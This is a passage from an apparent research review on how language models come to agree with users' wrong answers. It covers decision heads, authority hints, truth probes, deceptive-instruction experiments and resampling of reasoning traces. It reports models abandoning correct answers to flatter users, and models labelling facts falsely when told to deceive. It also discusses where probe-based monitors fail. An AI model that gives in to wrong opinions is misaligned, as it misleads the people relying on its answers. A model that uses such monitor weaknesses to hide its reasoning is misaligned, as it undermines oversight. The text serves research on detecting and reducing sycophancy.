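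Sun and colleagues traced the shift in attention to a single direction, which they call the option-routing feature, in the activations at the options' tokens. The decision head attends to the option with the highest value along this direction. The researchers could make a model choose any given option more often by changing the feature in the decision head's input. The four models picked the option the researchers had selected on 56% to 90% of the factual questions, against 25% by chance. Earlier heads set the feature based on key words in the appeal, such as the name of the promoted answer. Appeals still worked when the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, but less well, with wrong answers falling from 54% to 27% in Qwen3 4B. The same decision heads still had the largest effect, which agrees with the finding by Chen and colleagues about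 described opinions.

Decision heads are involved in justified changes of answer as well as in persuasion. Sun and colleagues tested them on questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, where a short passage leaves the answer open and a longer one settles it, so the model should change from "cannot be determined" to a definite answer. In Llama and Gemma, the same heads had the largest effect of any head. Copying a single head's output from the run with the longer passage into the run with the short one produced the justified change in 45% and 47% of cases, compared with 6% or less in Qwen. Disabling such a head would therefore make the model less able to learn from good evidence as well as less likely to give in to bad arguments. Chen and colleagues identify these heads with their own answer retrieval heads, and the locations agree, since the decision head in Llama 3 8B is in layer 17.

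Sun and colleagues found that the user's pressure changes the activations at the options, while Chen and colleagues found that it acts at the last token. The order of the prompt probably explains the difference, because each token in models of this type can attend only to tokens that come before it. Sun and colleagues placed the appeal between the question and the options, so it could affect the options' tokens. In the longer conversations that Chen and colleagues tested, the user rejects an answer after the options have appeared, so the rejection can't affect those tokens. It has to act through later tokens, including the last one, where the model computes what to look for. If this explanation is right, a monitor could not always detect the effect of a user's opinion by checking a single internal location.

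### Whether the source matters

Wang and colleagues found that a user's professed expertise hardly affects how often models agree, which counts against the explanation that models revise their beliefs. They tested three levels of claimed expertise, from beginners to researchers and recognised authorities. They report that agreement varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model, but their detailed results are less uniform. Pythia agreed with beginners 51.3% of the time and with the most advanced users 58.5% of the time. The differences were larger when the prompt stated the opinion in the third person ("they believe" instead of "I believe"). Llama then agreed with beginners 23.9% of the time, with intermediate users 37.6% and with advanced users 35.3%. Third-person wording reduced agreement by 13.6 points on average, so an opinion had more influence when the user personally held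 it.

Wang and colleagues say that expertise has a weak effect because the models do not represent it. Their evidence is that prompts with different levels of expertise formed overlapping clusters in activations near the end of the network. Activations there largely reflect the answer the model is about to give, so prompts that lead to the same answer would overlap even if earlier layers had distinguished their levels of expertise.

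*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a large effect of authority in models of similar size. The study used questions from the US medical licensing examination and added a hint after the options, attributing one wrong answer to a person at one of four stages of medical training. Without hints, the models answered roughly 60% of the questions correctly. On the questions they had answered correctly, a hint attributed to a board-certified physician reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect weakened with each step down in rank. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint changed 291 answers and the first-year student's changed 68.

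Joswin and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wang and colleagues to three differences in design: their sources held recognised professional roles instead of having a described level of skill, the roles matched the subject of the questions, and the hints were in the third person. The third explanation fits the earlier study's results, which showed larger differences in the third person. The two studies also placed the claim at different points in the prompt. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it increased sycophancy in all five models tested, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points. That effect is too small to explain the gap between a physician and a student, whose claims appeared in the same position.

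Like the experiments by Shapira and colleagues with sources of different reliability, the graded response suggests that the models revised their beliefs rather than agreeing blindly. It does not show whether they gave the physician the right weight, because every hint was false and the prompts did not include how often physicians are right.

Joswin and colleagues found that the answer changes at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers at which Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. Joswin and colleagues conclude from the logit lens that the hint has no measurable effect before those layers. However, Chen and colleagues' patching results show that the last token in both models already carries the user's opinion several layers earlier, in a form the logit lens does not detect.

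### Pushback uses different heads

Earlier research had located heads involved in the response to pushback, which doesn't name another answer for the model to look up. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along particular connections, to select the 64 heads that most influenced the model's response to a challenge. It then used ablation to check their role. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that the relevant heads in Gemma 3 mostly attend to the later part of the dialogue while the model gives its second answer. Neither finding shows whether these heads also respond to a stated opinion.

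Chen and colleagues directly compared two kinds of challenge. After the model had answered correctly, the user either rejected the answer and named another or said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After the second kind of challenge, Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it had reliably answered, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. That left only 12 usable questions for Gemma, too few to analyze individual heads. In Llama, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same for both kinds of challenge. Some heads contributed to the change of answer when the user only expressed doubt but counteracted it when the user named an alternative.

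Surprisingly, the probes showed that several of the heads that mattered only under pushback strongly encoded the correct answer just before the model abandoned it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the original answer, which leads the model to choose another option. This looks much closer to an override than anything they found for stated opinions, since the network represents the correct answer and appears to use that representation to move away from it.

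However, the correct answer was already in the conversation, because the model had given it one turn earlier. A head can read "Canberra" from the previous reply without the network representing it as true. The model's first answer was correct in every conversation analysed, so the probes could not distinguish the correct answer from the model's earlier answer. One could separate the two by writing a wrong first answer into the model's turn and then pushing back. If the same heads encoded the wrong answer, they would be tracking the earlier reply, and they might be just as active when a model rightly corrects itself.

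The claim that these heads suppress the original answer is also an inference from two findings. The heads encode that answer, and restoring their earlier output makes it more likely. A more direct test would measure whether their output to the residual stream lowers the original answer's score. Even without that test, the small overlap between the two sets of heads suggests that results about stated opinions do not carry over to pushback. A monitor or treatment built on the opinion heads would probably miss many cases in which a user only expresses doubt.

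### What the last token leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from the last token before the answer, which limits what a missing signal can prove. Joswin and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from a missing signal. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct option's letter from the last token, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where a physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%. Both a linear and a more flexible probe failed this way, and the researchers conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

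Chance accuracy with four options is 25%, so a result of 5% means that the probes were systematically detecting something else, which according to Joswin and colleagues was the hinted answer. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so a probe trained on such runs may learn to detect the upcoming output. Its failure after a hint would then show only that the model is about to give a different answer, which is already clear from the reply. Testing whether any trace of the correct letter remains at the last token would require training new probes on the runs with hints. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each condition and still found little information about the correct answer in the output of the opinion heads, but individual heads carry only part of the information present at that token.

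Erasure is impossible at the tokens that come before the pressure. Those tokens cannot attend to anything later in the prompt, so their activations are the same as in the neutral run at every layer. How much of the prompt this protects depends on the order that each study used:

| Study | Order of the prompt | Parts that the pressure cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Opinion, question, options | Neither the question nor the options |
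| Sun and colleagues | Question, appeal, options | The question |
| Joswin and colleagues | Question, options, hint | The question and the options |

The claim of erasure thus comes from the design in which the hint could erase the least, because the physician's hint comes after the list of options. If the network marks the correct option as it reads the list, the hint cannot remove that mark and can change only what later tokens retrieve.

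Another experiment by Joswin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For each question, they copied the last token's activation from the run with the physician's hint into the run without a hint, by adding the difference between the two activations. When they did this at the layer where the hinted answer normally takes over, the model gave the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of cases. The remaining cases suggest that later layers were still drawing on other parts of the prompt. Averaging the differences over all questions produced a vector with almost no effect, and the researchers conclude that there is no general signal for trusting authority. But the hints named different letters on different questions, so the parts that favoured particular letters would have largely cancelled out in the average.

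One of their examples is also hard to reconcile with erasure. Asked to reason in writing about a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin, Gemma correctly worked out that the patient's urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate. It then chose the physician's option, which listed raised bicarbonate, so the relevant knowledge was present and in use but did not determine the choice. In another example, Qwen changed the medical facts to fit the hint, attributing a caramel-like odour to the wrong disease. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common either pattern is.

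In runs where persuasion had succeeded, Sun and colleagues' probes distinguished the tokens of the correct option from those of the promoted option with 81% to 90% accuracy on new questions. The network may still represent the correct option as correct while choosing the other. But the probes could equally be detecting which option the user argued for, because the promoted option was always wrong in these data and the researchers left out the two options that nobody had promoted. Comparing the correct option with those two would help show which explanation is right, as would including cases where the user argues for the correct answer.

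The same uncertainty affects the remedy Sun and colleagues propose, a small trained correction to the decision heads. It raised accuracy under persuasion by between 12 and 41 percentage points while preserving at least 95% of the models' answers to neutral versions of questions they had answered correctly. The correction may work by using a remaining signal of correctness, or by steering the models away from whatever the user promotes. In the second case, it would make the models worse when the user is right.

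None of these four studies tested whether the network's activations at the tokens of the user's claim contained a signal of whether it was true, so the networks could have encoded the user's error there even in runs where the opinion changed what they retrieved.

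## Evidence from probes for the truth of the user's claim

Researchers can use probes trained on true and false statements to test whether a model represents a user's opinion as false. Before such probes were used to study sycophancy, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent truth linearly, so that a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, describe the later disagreement over how widely such a direction applies. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others, but some failed on negated sentences or on different tasks. Researchers later traced the negation failures to a second dimension and found that training on more than 40 datasets made probes more robust.

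### Heads that respond to false statements and to mistaken users

Pandey used truth directions to argue that models register a user's error and agree anyway. The study covered twelve open-weight models from five laboratories, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In another set, built from different questions, the model has to label a bare statement true or false. For each set, Pandey took 200 pairs of true and false versions, averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt separately for each version, and subtracted the true average from the false one to get a direction. In the Australian example, the first set would compare a user who says Sydney with a user who says Canberra, and the second would compare the two bare statements. Pandey calls the direction from the first set the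 sycophancy direction.

The same subtraction gives a score for each attention head:

w = ‖W_O (v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

The terms v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the head's average outputs for the false and true versions, and W_O is the matrix through which the head writes to the residual stream. A head scores high if it writes something very different when the claim is false. Pandey ranked the heads once for users' claims and once for bare statements, then compared the top heads from each ranking, using roughly the square root of the total number of heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so the comparison used the top 15 from each. Two random sets of 15 would share about one head (15²/208), but these shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared proportion ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap was 4 to 7 times the level expected by chance for sentiment and topic tasks, compared with 12 to 25 times for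 tasks that involve correctness.

This score measures how much a head's output changes, but not how that change affects the reply. Pandey measured the effect on the reply in three of the smaller models, using activation patching on single heads. By this measure, the two lists of 15 heads shared ten in Gemma-2-2B and eleven in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B. The case for shared heads is therefore weakest in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most detailed tracing results, in which Chen and colleagues found that a few early heads carry the user's opinion.

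In the study's best-known result, setting the shared heads' output to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on bare statements went from 69% to 70%. Removing only the sycophancy direction from the residual stream had similar effects in larger models, raising agreement from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

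These experiments show that the models use the signal to disagree with mistaken users, since they often stop disagreeing when it is removed. But this is evidence about how models resist wrong opinions, and it suggests a second explanation for ordinary sycophancy. The altered Gemma agrees because it has lost a signal that the user is wrong. The unaltered Gemma might agree with 28% of wrong opinions for the same reason, if the signal was weak or missing on those questions. To support the claim that the model overrides the signal, the signal would have to be present at its usual strength in the runs where the model agrees.

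A model would score 69% on average if it knew 38% of the answers and guessed "true" or "false" for the rest, because half of its guesses would be right. Pandey doesn't describe checking whether the model knew the answer to each question, so some of the 28% may reflect ignorance rather than sycophantic agreement.

The direction of the effect also varies. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion before the ablation, and zeroing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the result in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey then ablated all the heads in a model and restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two heads was enough to return Gemma-2-2B to its normal rate of agreement, and restoring one in Phi-4 produced 41% agreement, compared with 1% in the intact model. Agreement can therefore increase when these heads are removed, and also when a few of them are restored while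 all other heads remain ablated. The shared heads clearly influence the reply, but their effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so the claim that they serve to resist pressure holds for some of the models at most.

### A truth signal or a deference signal

Pandey's design supports the objection by Chen and colleagues that these heads probably reflect truthfulness. Both users in the comparison state an opinion and ask the model to confirm it, so the subtraction cancels the effect of this pressure and leaves the effect of the claim being false. A head that represented deference equally in both cases would score zero.

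The results for contested opinions support the same conclusion. Pandey also computed a direction for agreement with opinions on questions that have no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The highest-ranked heads again overlapped, but the opinion direction was almost at right angles to the factual one, with a cosine below 0.14 in all five models tested. (The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.) If the sycophancy direction represented deference, it should have captured deference on matters of taste too. Zeroing the shared heads also had only small effects on agreement with opinions, and these had opposite signs in Gemma and Llama.

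The objection weakens the label "sycophancy direction" more than it weakens the claim that models register errors. A truth signal that responds to users' assertions is what the "registered" half of "registered and overridden" requires. In Gemma-2-2B, the shared heads attend to the same places in both versions of the prompt, mainly punctuation and the words of "Am I correct?", so the difference in their output must come from information already stored at those positions. This suggests that the network evaluates the claim before the last token. The comparison cannot show the "overridden" half, because nothing in it would identify the components that do the overriding.

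As with the probes of Joswin and colleagues, the signal could just reflect the reply the model is about to give. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of wrong opinions, so the average for wrong opinions comes mostly from runs that end in "no", while correct opinions usually lead to "yes". When Pandey converted the shared direction into words, one end favoured "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Bare statements have the same problem, because the model normally answers "false" to a false one. Both sets of prompts would share a direction for rejecting claims whether or not the network represents truth separately from its answer.

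Averaging over all the runs makes this worse. Suppose the signal has strength s whenever Gemma resists and is absent whenever it gives in. The average over wrong opinions would still be 0.72s, so the direction would seem reliable even though the network contained no such signal in the sycophantic runs.

### Runs in which the model gave in

Only one of Pandey's analyses explicitly separates the runs in which the model agreed with a wrong opinion from those in which it resisted. At each layer, it uses the logit lens to compare the two possible answers, then subtracts the average for the sycophantic runs from the average for the resistant ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaks at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and falls to 8.9 by the final layer. In Mistral-7B, it falls from 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey interprets the peak and later fall as detection followed by override.

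That interpretation does not follow from a difference between groups. Suppose the correct answer leads by ten points in both groups halfway through the network, and late layers then reverse the lead only in the runs that end in agreement. The difference between groups would be zero halfway through and largest at the end. In Gemma and Mistral, the groups are furthest apart before the end, which could happen even if the sycophantic runs never favoured the correct answer. Plotting the sycophantic runs separately would show whether they did. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference stays near zero for most layers and is largest at the last one. This is closer to what a late override would produce, but it would also appear if neither group had formed a preference until then.

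Qwen3-8B provides better evidence, although Pandey treats its 100% rate of agreement with wrong opinions mainly as an obstacle to measurement. That rate means the model gave in on every wrong-opinion run. Pandey trained a probe to separate wrong from correct opinions in this model, then applied it to bare statements. The probe scored a randomly chosen false statement as more false than a randomly chosen true one 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85), where guessing would give 50%. The activations must have differed according to whether the user was right, even though the model's answer did not, which is hard to reconcile with blind agreement.

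However, Qwen3-8B also agreed with every contested opinion and scored 50% on true-or-false statements. A model that gave the same answer to everything would produce all three figures. Qwen3-8B's behaviour may reflect the prompt format more than deference to a user, so the probe shows only that information about correctness can be present without affecting the answer.

The same test gave 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey estimates that a working monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms.

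Ying and colleagues tested the transfer in the other direction. They first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions from MMLU without an opinion. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who endorsed one of the options. They counted an example as sycophantic only if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. They paired it with an example that had the same biography and question, but in which the expert endorsed the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement or a coming "yes".

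The researchers trained truth probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. The probes transferred well across these kinds but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic examples, close to guessing. A probe trained on the sycophantic examples themselves scored above 0.95 on new ones, and a probe trained on all the data together performed well on every kind. The results were much the same when the researchers kept only the questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

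So the network's activations do differ between giving in to the expert and agreeing sincerely, but not mainly along the direction that separates ordinary true statements from false ones. The user's answer matches the model's own preference in the sincere examples and conflicts with it in the sycophantic ones, so the successful probe may be detecting conflict or reduced confidence rather than a judgement that the reply is false. Conflict would still mean that something in the run opposes the user's answer, but not that the network has labelled that answer as untrue.

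Pandey thus disagrees with Ying and colleagues about transfer, and Pandey's explanation does not account for the gap. Pandey argues that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up features specific to each task, whereas directions based on group averages capture only what the tasks share. But Pandey's own figures of 0.83 to 0.85 came from logistic regression probes on the residual stream, the same type that Ying and colleagues used.

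The choice of runs is a more likely cause. Pandey's data for Gemma and Mistral include runs in which the model resisted, and these may supply most of the signal. The question format could also contribute. "The best answer is (D)" is true or false only relative to a list of options, unlike "Canberra is the capital of Australia", so a probe trained on complete statements might fail on letter answers even when the user gives no opinion. Testing the truth probes on right and wrong letter answers without a user opinion would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

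### Changes in behaviour after training

If a model's sycophancy came from failing to notice errors, training that reduced it should improve the truth signal. Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base weights with updated later training:

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
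| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Behaviour changed far more than the overlap between heads did. Pandey concludes that training suppressed the route to agreement and left error detection in place. The last row fits a slightly different account, in which the newer model relies more on the truth signal to contradict users. The signal accounts for only part of the difference, since with the direction removed, the newer model still agrees with about 30% of wrong opinions and the older one with about 50%. Meta's update also changed many other things, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training caused the effect.

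Pandey avoids that problem with a controlled experiment on two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Pandey trained them with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to favour one over the other. The 1,000 pairs rewarded disagreement with users who were wrong and agreement with users who were right. Pandey also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC for probes transferred from users' claims to bare statements changed by 0.008 and 0.026 respectively, within the 0.05 margin that Pandey had set in advance.

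This is reasonable evidence that the training did not have to create a truth signal. It is harder to tell whether training strengthened an existing one, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples. Doubling the strength of the signal in every run would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but later components might then respond to a signal that previously had no effect on them. AUROC also averages over all the test statements, so it is weak evidence about the particular questions on which the model stopped giving in.

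Ying and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that training after the initial phase reorganises the truth signal. They compared chat models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. Truth probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic examples in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

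Both results can be right. Turning a text predictor into an assistant is a much larger change than adjusting an existing assistant with 1,000 examples, and it may separate the signal for sycophantic replies from the one for ordinary falsehoods before any later adjustment. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their experiment shows that the separation accompanies chat training, but not whether it causes the sycophancy.

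### Instructions and conversations that reverse the reading

A truth probe is useful only if the model represents truth the same way in a sycophantic run as in the probe's training data. Telling a model to lie is an extreme test of this. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues asked models to judge factual statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under neutral instructions and 10% when told to deceive. Probes could predict each model's answer from its activations under all three instructions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 of Llama and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B.

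Long and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge of the facts survives and that later layers only select the opposite word. But they trained their probes to predict the answer the model was told to give, not the truth. A model that always obeys an instruction to lie answers "false" to every true statement and "true" to every false one. Under that instruction, a probe for the answer is also a probe for the truth with the labels swapped, so high accuracy cannot show which of the two the network represents. A better test would train a probe under honest instructions and apply it under dishonest ones. The probe should still classify statements correctly if it tracks truth, and its labels should reverse if it tracks the answer.

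Lampinen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a first version of their factuality classifier for Gemma 3, trained on questions with no other context. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with inverted answers. Before the instruction, the classifier had separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. Afterwards, it ranked the non-factual answers above the factual ones. It had apparently learned to identify the appropriate answer, which in ordinary use is also the factual one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that stayed the same when the instruction reversed the model's behaviour. The reversals in long role-playing conversations described earlier happened even with this more robust version.

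Some of their other results suggest that the probe's reading follows the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung with each speaker's turn. Science-fiction stories on similar themes, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Replaying a conversation written by another model changed the readings about as much as a conversation with Gemma itself. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version than in the largest, and the 4-billion version showed little change. A probe that is stable in a small model may therefore not be stable in a larger one.

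Models still represent literal truth to some extent under such instructions. Ying and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on these inverted labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements. Swapping the labels gives 0.72, so the probe had learned something that still followed literal truth fairly well despite the role.

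The consequences for sycophancy depend on the length of the exchange. Pandey's prompts consist of a single question, so the meaning of the direction has little opportunity to drift. In a long argument about Australia's capital, a probe might begin to mark "Sydney" as true, either because the model had revised its belief or because it was now playing a character who believes this. Checking the probe on unrelated facts would not distinguish these explanations, since its results on those facts can stay stable throughout the conversation. Asking about consequences of the disputed fact, such as which city houses the federal parliament, would be more informative.

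### Shortcuts that a probe can take

A probe can accurately detect a property that may play no part in the model's answer. Ying and colleagues found a case of this in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, whereas steering along the general truth direction, shared by all kinds, lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to changing the odds by 5% to 7%, but they suggest that a direction can work well for monitoring even if the model does not rely on it to choose an answer.

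The remedy is to intervene and compare the effect with that of an equally large disturbance elsewhere. Pandey did this by zeroing the shared heads and, separately, random heads matched for the size of their weights. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the balance between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91 logits, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads. In Mistral-7B the shifts were 0.45 and 0.31, so most of the apparent effect there might have come from disabling any heads with weights of that size.

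A probe might also compute the answer itself. The activations contain the question and the user's answer, and a flexible enough classifier could use them to judge whether that answer is correct, even if the network never did. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested for this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. Their probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, although the model's own answer was wrong in half the examples. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded wherever the two numbers were readable. The individual digits of both numbers could be read at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum became readable only in much deeper layers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan do not claim that the network holds a clean copy of the right answer, and think it more likely that the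 probes sharpen partial, noisy information about it.

For factual claims, we can similarly check at which layer a truth signal appears. The words of the question and of the user's answer are available from the first layer, so a signal that appears only later is more likely to have been computed by the network. Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality in Gemma 3 becomes reliably readable about a third of the way through the layers.

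A probe can also score well by memorising questions. Llama-70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. If "Australia" and "Sydney" appear together in both the training and the test data, the probe can recognise the pair without detecting truth. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe performs when there is nothing to learn, and Chen and colleagues used this as the baseline for their probes of individual heads. Pandey used different questions for training and testing. Long and colleagues went further by withholding whole topics. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) divides its data by relation, so a probe trained on one kind of fact is tested on another, such as a person's political party.

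A probe meant to detect that the user's claim is false may instead detect that the model agrees with it, because in most datasets the model agrees in the sycophantic examples and disagrees in the others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by making 29% of its non-sycophantic examples cases of genuine agreement. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would get all of these wrong. But it would get the other 71% right, along with every sycophantic example, for an accuracy of about 86% on a balanced test with the same mixture. A high overall score can therefore hide this failure unless researchers report accuracy on genuine agreement separately.

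Keeping the model's agreement constant removes this shortcut completely, and the studies that do so have other weaknesses:

| Study | What differs between the two groups | Source of the reply | Knowledge check | Agreement in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Whether the user's claim is true | None yet, since the reading comes before the reply | None described | Only where the model always agrees |
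| Ying and colleagues | Whether the user's answer matches the model's original one | The model | The model's own neutral answer | Yes |
| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Whether the user's claim is true | Text supplied by the researchers | One small model judged the facts | Yes |

Supplying the model's reply gives researchers exact control over its wording, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* could build its sycophancy data from 71,708 pairs of true and false claims. But the model did not generate the agreeable reply attributed to it, and might have corrected the user if left to answer. The knowledge check is also weak because it assumes that larger models know the facts that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a version of the smallest model in the study, judged correctly.

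Ying and colleagues avoid both problems, but they read the activations during the reply, after the model has committed to an answer. A more direct test would probe the activations at the user's words, using only runs in which the model later accepted a false claim despite retaining the relevant knowledge. This would test whether the model represented the claim as false before it replied.

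## Evidence from written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A researcher can stop the model after any sentence and have it generate a new continuation, to test whether it could still reach the correct answer from that point in the run. The trace also shows whether a model that ended by accepting Sydney as Australia's capital wrote "Canberra" along the way. But a model can write down reasons that had no effect on its answer, and a trace isn't a transcript of the network's computation, so researchers have to measure each sentence's influence.

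### Resampling after each sentence

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer, using a resampling method adapted from Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025). They took school science questions from the ARC dataset. A bare "I think it's X" rarely swayed the models, so they put each question at the end of a five-turn conversation in which the user shared uncertainty or a personal stake. To check that a model knew the answer, they asked each question ten times without the conversation and kept those it answered correctly more than half the time. A model guessing among four options would meet this threshold on only about 2% of questions, but a model that gets a question wrong four times in ten would also meet it.

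To measure a sentence's effect, they had the model write 20 continuations from just before the sentence and 20 from just after it:

Imp(s_k) = A(k − 1) − A(k)

Here A(k) is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer when generated from the first k sentences. If 14 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 3 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points is a sycophantic anchor, and one that raises it by at least 50 is a correct reasoning anchor.

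The most detailed results come from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Of 509 traces, 101 ended in agreement with the user, and 87% of those contained at least one anchor. A 50-point change requires accuracy of at least 50% either before or after the anchor. So in 87% of the sycophantic traces, at least half of the continuations from some point reached the correct answer, with the user's suggestion still in the conversation. As in the ablation experiments by Chen and colleagues, the knowledge was available in the runs that ended in sycophancy.

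Only 13% of the correct traces contained an anchor. Duszenko and colleagues infer that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many. A ceiling effect could produce the same contrast, because no sentence can raise accuracy by 50 points when it starts at 80%.

The number of anchors is also puzzling. The researchers report 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or about 14 per trace if all came from the 101 sycophantic traces. But the importance scores in a trace add up to its opening accuracy minus its closing accuracy, which cannot exceed 1. To produce 14 anchors, accuracy would have to fall by 0.5, recover and fall again many times, and a sentence followed by a recovery has not committed the model to an answer.

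### Predicting the lean towards the user

At the end of each sentence, the researchers also measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's. They appended "the answer is:" with each option in turn and took the logarithm of the ratio between two of the resulting probabilities:

r = ln [ P(correct) / P(suggested) ]

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the suggested one 0.6, r = ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. In one trace, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. When the model mentioned the tsunami in its fifth sentence, r fell from +5.4 to −2.4, so the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 in favour of the suggested one.

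The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of each sentence to identify anchors, and regression models to predict r. Three of the four language models they studied had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, Falcon-H1R, combines a transformer with Mamba, a design that carries information forward in a separate running state. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. R² is the share of the variation in r that a regression model explains.

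| Model | Telling sycophantic from correct anchors | R² (linear / small neural network) | Detecting anchors from activations | Detecting anchors from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 0.46 / 0.74 | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 0.14 / 0.58 | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 0.21 / 0.54 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 0.28 / 0.48 | 75.2% | 72.3% |

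The last two columns use a looser threshold of 20 points. The Llama model was the only one whose activations clearly revealed more than a simple count of the words in the sentence. At the 50-point threshold, the probes also beat the word count by 5 and 3 points in the two Qwen models. For Falcon, Duszenko and colleagues suggest that the signal is in the Mamba state, which their probes did not read. That is hard to reconcile with two of Falcon's other results, the 79.3% for distinguishing the two kinds of anchor and the neural network's R² of 0.58. Both results are the second best among the four models and come from activations that the probes did read.

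The probes may also have learned to recognise individual conversations. The researchers balanced the classes when they split the data, but they don't mention keeping all the sentences of one conversation on the same side of the split. The blogger haliseker shows how much this can matter in *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, where a probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma with an AUROC of 0.788, but knowing only which dilemma it was gave 0.783.

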